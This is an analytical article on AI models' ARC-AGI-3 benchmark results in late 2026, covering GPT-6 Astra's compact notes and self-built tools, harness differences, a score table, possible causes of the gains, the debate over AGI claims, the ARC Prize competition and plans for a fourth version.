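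The squaring in the score, which critics attacked in the spring, therefore matters little for the best models. They lose most of their points by failing to finish levels and very few by finishing them slowly.

ARC Prize describes the result as surpassing human parity in action efficiency, which is correct by its own measure. But the measure favours a model, because Astra loses no points for thinking longer between actions, while people earned more by finishing games quickly and so had good reason to try things instead of thinking them through. Astra therefore needed less interaction with the games than people did, but may have needed as much thought or more.

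It also finished far more of the games than a typical person. OpenAI estimated in July that human testers averaged 48% on the public games. Even Astra's 62.7% is higher, though it comes from the hidden games.

### Shorthand notes and home-made tools

Astra's notes on the Standard harness were unusually compact. ARC Prize had seen other models write in shorthand, but found Astra's more precise and denser with information. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to change the length and direction of coloured mechanisms. One of Astra's plans for this game reads:

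```
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
```

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours. The plan is to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, shorten the colour-10 mechanism to length 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1. Another note records where the controls are. For example, `14+=(59,11)` means that clicking at those coordinates lengthens the colour-14 mechanism. In wa30, Astra's notes recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

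Notes like these give a model most of what it needs to continue after the harness discards its reasoning. In the spring, models often noticed what an action did but then failed to use that knowledge. An ordered plan with exact coordinates makes that mistake less likely.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that provides a sandbox for running code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, such as programs that read the board, simulated the game or searched for a route. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then one for the combat rules and another for the patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened on the screen.

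People in the human study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Astra scored 99.9% without these programs in the adapter runs, which provided no such sandbox.

### Scores through November 2026

ARC Prize lists ARC-AGI-3 scores for fifteen models dated between 2 September and 20 November 2026:

| Model | Company | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
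|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 29 September | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
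| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 21 September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |
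| Mercury 3 Preview | Inception | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.17% |

The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Astra's 99.95% must come from the Provider Adapter harness, because its best score on the Standard harness was 62.7%. The other scores above 96% may also come from the Provider Adapter harness, but that is a guess, since ARC Prize says only that ARC-AGI-3 results use one harness or the other.

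This makes the top of the table hard to interpret. If GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% with an adapter, it leads Astra by less than three percentage points in a single game. If it used the Standard harness, it improved on Astra by 37 points and solved the games under the conditions the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to handle. Some of the low-scoring models might also do better with an adapter.

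Six models scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, seven scored about 10% or less, and two fell in between. ARC-AGI-2 scores are a poor guide to which group a model belongs to. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Every model that did well on ARC-AGI-3's games also did well on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles, but some models did well only on the puzzles.

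### Better memory

Better memory handling, more general ability and practice on similar games could each have contributed to the rise from 0.5% in the spring. Memory is the easiest to measure, because OpenAI and ARC Prize have run the same models with and without it:

| Model | Minimal official harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% (semi-private), 13.3% (public) | 38.3% (public) |
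| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% (semi-private) | 99.9% (semi-private) |

The memory features added about 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points on the official harness and about 60 with the memory features. The comparison with memory features is rougher because it mixes public and hidden games, and OpenAI measured Sol's 38.3% itself. Still, in both comparisons, changing the model added more than changing the harness. Sol also had similar memory features in July and still failed most of the test. Constantin's headline, which credits the score to the harness and not the model, is therefore too strong.

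Astra may also have become better at managing its own memory, which would raise its score on the Standard harness as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding specific passages in very long texts, compared with 73.8% for Sol. OpenAI also introduced a feature in the coding program Codex that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. Using this feature takes much the same skill as the Standard harness.

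Outside developers have achieved very high scores with models available before Astra. Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public games with the Strands Agents toolkit. It could search a log file of every board and move, and it wrote 734 scripts to help it play. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels, and that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after learning from manuals the GPT-5.6 agent had written.

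These results suggest that by August the leading models could play such games well with enough support. But the results come from public games, which anyone can study in advance, and a model that reads a manual doesn't have to discover the rules. Both the software and the models had improved since the spring. In March, Opus 4.6 scored only 36% on the same games with Symbolica's harness.

### More general ability

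If general ability drove the rise, models that do well at other kinds of work should also do well at the games. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into an Intelligence Index, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results for five models that also have ARC-AGI-3 scores:

| Model | Intelligence Index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 0.40% |
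| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 | 35.00% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 96.37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 97.46% |

The two measures rise together, as expected if both reflect general ability. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains on the index partly to stronger agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out tasks over many steps, which the games also require.

The step from Sol to Astra fits less well, because Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness but only 61.2 to Sol's 60.9 on the earlier version of the index that OpenAI cites. Buntz (2026) also noted in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on this index.

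But an average can hide large gains in particular skills. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra scored only slightly higher than Sol on science questions (96.0% against 94.6%) and one set of programming tasks (74.1% against 72.7%). Its lead was much larger on Terminal-Bench Science (64.6% against 22.4%), AutomationBench (41.4% against 18.1%), and finding the right item on a computer screen (92.7% against 76.9%). Astra improved most in areas such as long tasks and reading a screen, which resemble what the games require.

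ARC-AGI-3 also turns modest gains in reliability into large gains in score. Suppose a game has six levels, and a model has the same chance of finishing each level it reaches, always at human pace:

| Chance of finishing each level | Average score for the game |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 96% |

A model that fails an early level never reaches the later ones, which carry most of the weight. Raising the success rate on each level from 60% to 90% therefore raises the score by almost 50 points. Real levels differ in difficulty, but this helps explain how a model could go from a low score to a near-perfect one without special preparation, and why so few models are in the middle of the table.

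### Practice on similar games

The evidence for genre-specific training is mostly circumstantial, as it was when The Decoder raised the possibility for Opus 5. Companies had months to build imitations of the public games, and Astra did no better than Opus 5 on the private Witness puzzles. The almost unchanged index score from Sol to Astra also suggests such training.

OpenAI states that the two settings it changed for Astra "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". That statement covers the harness, not the games or other data that OpenAI used to train the model.

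The differences between models are also consistent with practice. If Anthropic or Google trained on thousands of small games and Thinking Machines did not, models with similar ARC-AGI-2 scores could easily score 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. But Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% nine days after Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44%. Either the company gave its smaller model much less of this practice, or practice does little for a model that isn't already capable enough. In Ning and colleagues' experiment, training on path-drawing games helped a model with 27 billion parameters but not one with 9 billion, so the second explanation is plausible.

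Practice and general ability are also hard to separate in principle, because habits a model learned from many unfamiliar games could help it elsewhere. A convincing test would need games in a quite different format and results for models whose developers disclose what they trained on.

### Saturation without a claim of AGI

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. Its results table lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra used OpenAI's own harness settings. The other two scores came from the official minimal harness, so the table makes the improvement look larger than it was.

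Constantin says The Next Web, the news site that published her article, had itself repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness. The developer Simon Willison called the 99.9% score the most impressive of Astra's results, but said that it depended on the adapter and that Astra scored 62.7% with the default harness.

Constantin also writes that OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published with the launch. In its own analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation wrote that Astra represents meaningful progress toward generalisation but that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Its reason was that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of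 the complexity of the real world.

This agrees with the foundation's warning at launch that a saturated benchmark would not prove AGI. It is harder to reconcile with some of the publicity. In the spring, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as a possible canary in the coal mine and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress toward AGI. Scores improved extremely rapidly, so by Chollet's standard the progress was real. But if a model can score 99.9% without being an AGI, the test cannot be used to determine when AGI has arrived.

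Case and Danger argue that people have misunderstood the series from the start. In their view, Chollet designed the original test to detect a minimum of fluid intelligence, not to show whether AGI had arrived. They compare it to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as a basic early test of machine vision. A system that could not read the digits was unlikely to recognise more complicated images, but one that could read them might still fail on those images.

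They also belong to a group of researchers, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who have long favoured combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. Astra's shorthand and game-solving programs give this group some support, since the model did well while writing out rules in symbolic form. However, Astra wrote the notation itself, so OpenAI did not have to build a separate symbolic system.

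### The 2026 competition

Commercial models cannot enter the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize's yearly competition because entries have to run without internet access, so GPT-6.2's perfect score does not win a prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes, including $700,000 for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

ARC Prize awarded the first of two milestone prizes, worth $37,500, for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. All three winners used language models small enough to run on the competition's machines:

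| Place | Entry | Model | How it plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Duck (Tufa Labs) | Qwen 3.6 27B | Writes and runs Python code |
| 2 | Reki | Gemma 4 31B | Looks at images of the board and plans one to four actions |
| 3 | forge (Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad) | Gemma 4 31B | Much like Reki, with adjustable settings |

The Duck can view the board as a picture, as text or through a tool that zooms in on one area. When its context window fills up, it deletes the oldest messages, as the official harness had done with Sol. But it stores the state of the game in Python variables, which may make up for some of what it loses. Reki instead writes a reflection on the game about every ten steps, and it stops clicking on a type of object after repeated clicks have no effect.

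Simple designs did best. Tufa Labs found that its hand-made tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. Murad built a system in which the model proposed several actions and an arbiter chose among them, but his best run had all of these additions switched off. The commercial results were similar in one respect, since Astra also did well with tools it had designed itself. Murad also warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the competition leaderboard.

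The second milestone closed on 30 September, and ARC Prize does not appear to have published final results for this track. A perfect score in 2026 looks unlikely. DeepSeek publishes models that developers can run themselves, and its best official score on the semi-private games was 5.81% in October. A good harness might raise that a lot, but competitors have to run their systems on much weaker hardware than DeepSeek uses.

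### Plans for a fourth version

Case and Danger (2026) noted that ARC Prize had released no official material on ARC-AGI-4, but they expected the benchmark to test open-ended innovation. Consistent with this, ARC Prize said in its analysis of Astra that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

The foundation's research summit, held with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in Boston on 23 October, also touched on these subjects. ARC Prize's list of speakers included a co-creator of novelty search, a method that rewards a program for producing something new instead of for getting closer to a set goal.

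Current systems have more obvious trouble with this kind of work. Buntz contrasts Astra's scores with a preprint on AI agents that worked as researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. The agents reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments competently, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers received "reject" and "strong reject" ratings.

Open-ended work will be harder to score than the games, because each level of ARC-AGI-3 has a winning condition and a human action count, and an invention has neither. The human comparison may also have to change. Ordinary people can work out an unfamiliar game in a few minutes, but hardly any could improve an AI system. If the fourth test measures the ability to improve AI systems, it will no longer follow the foundation's motto of "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI".
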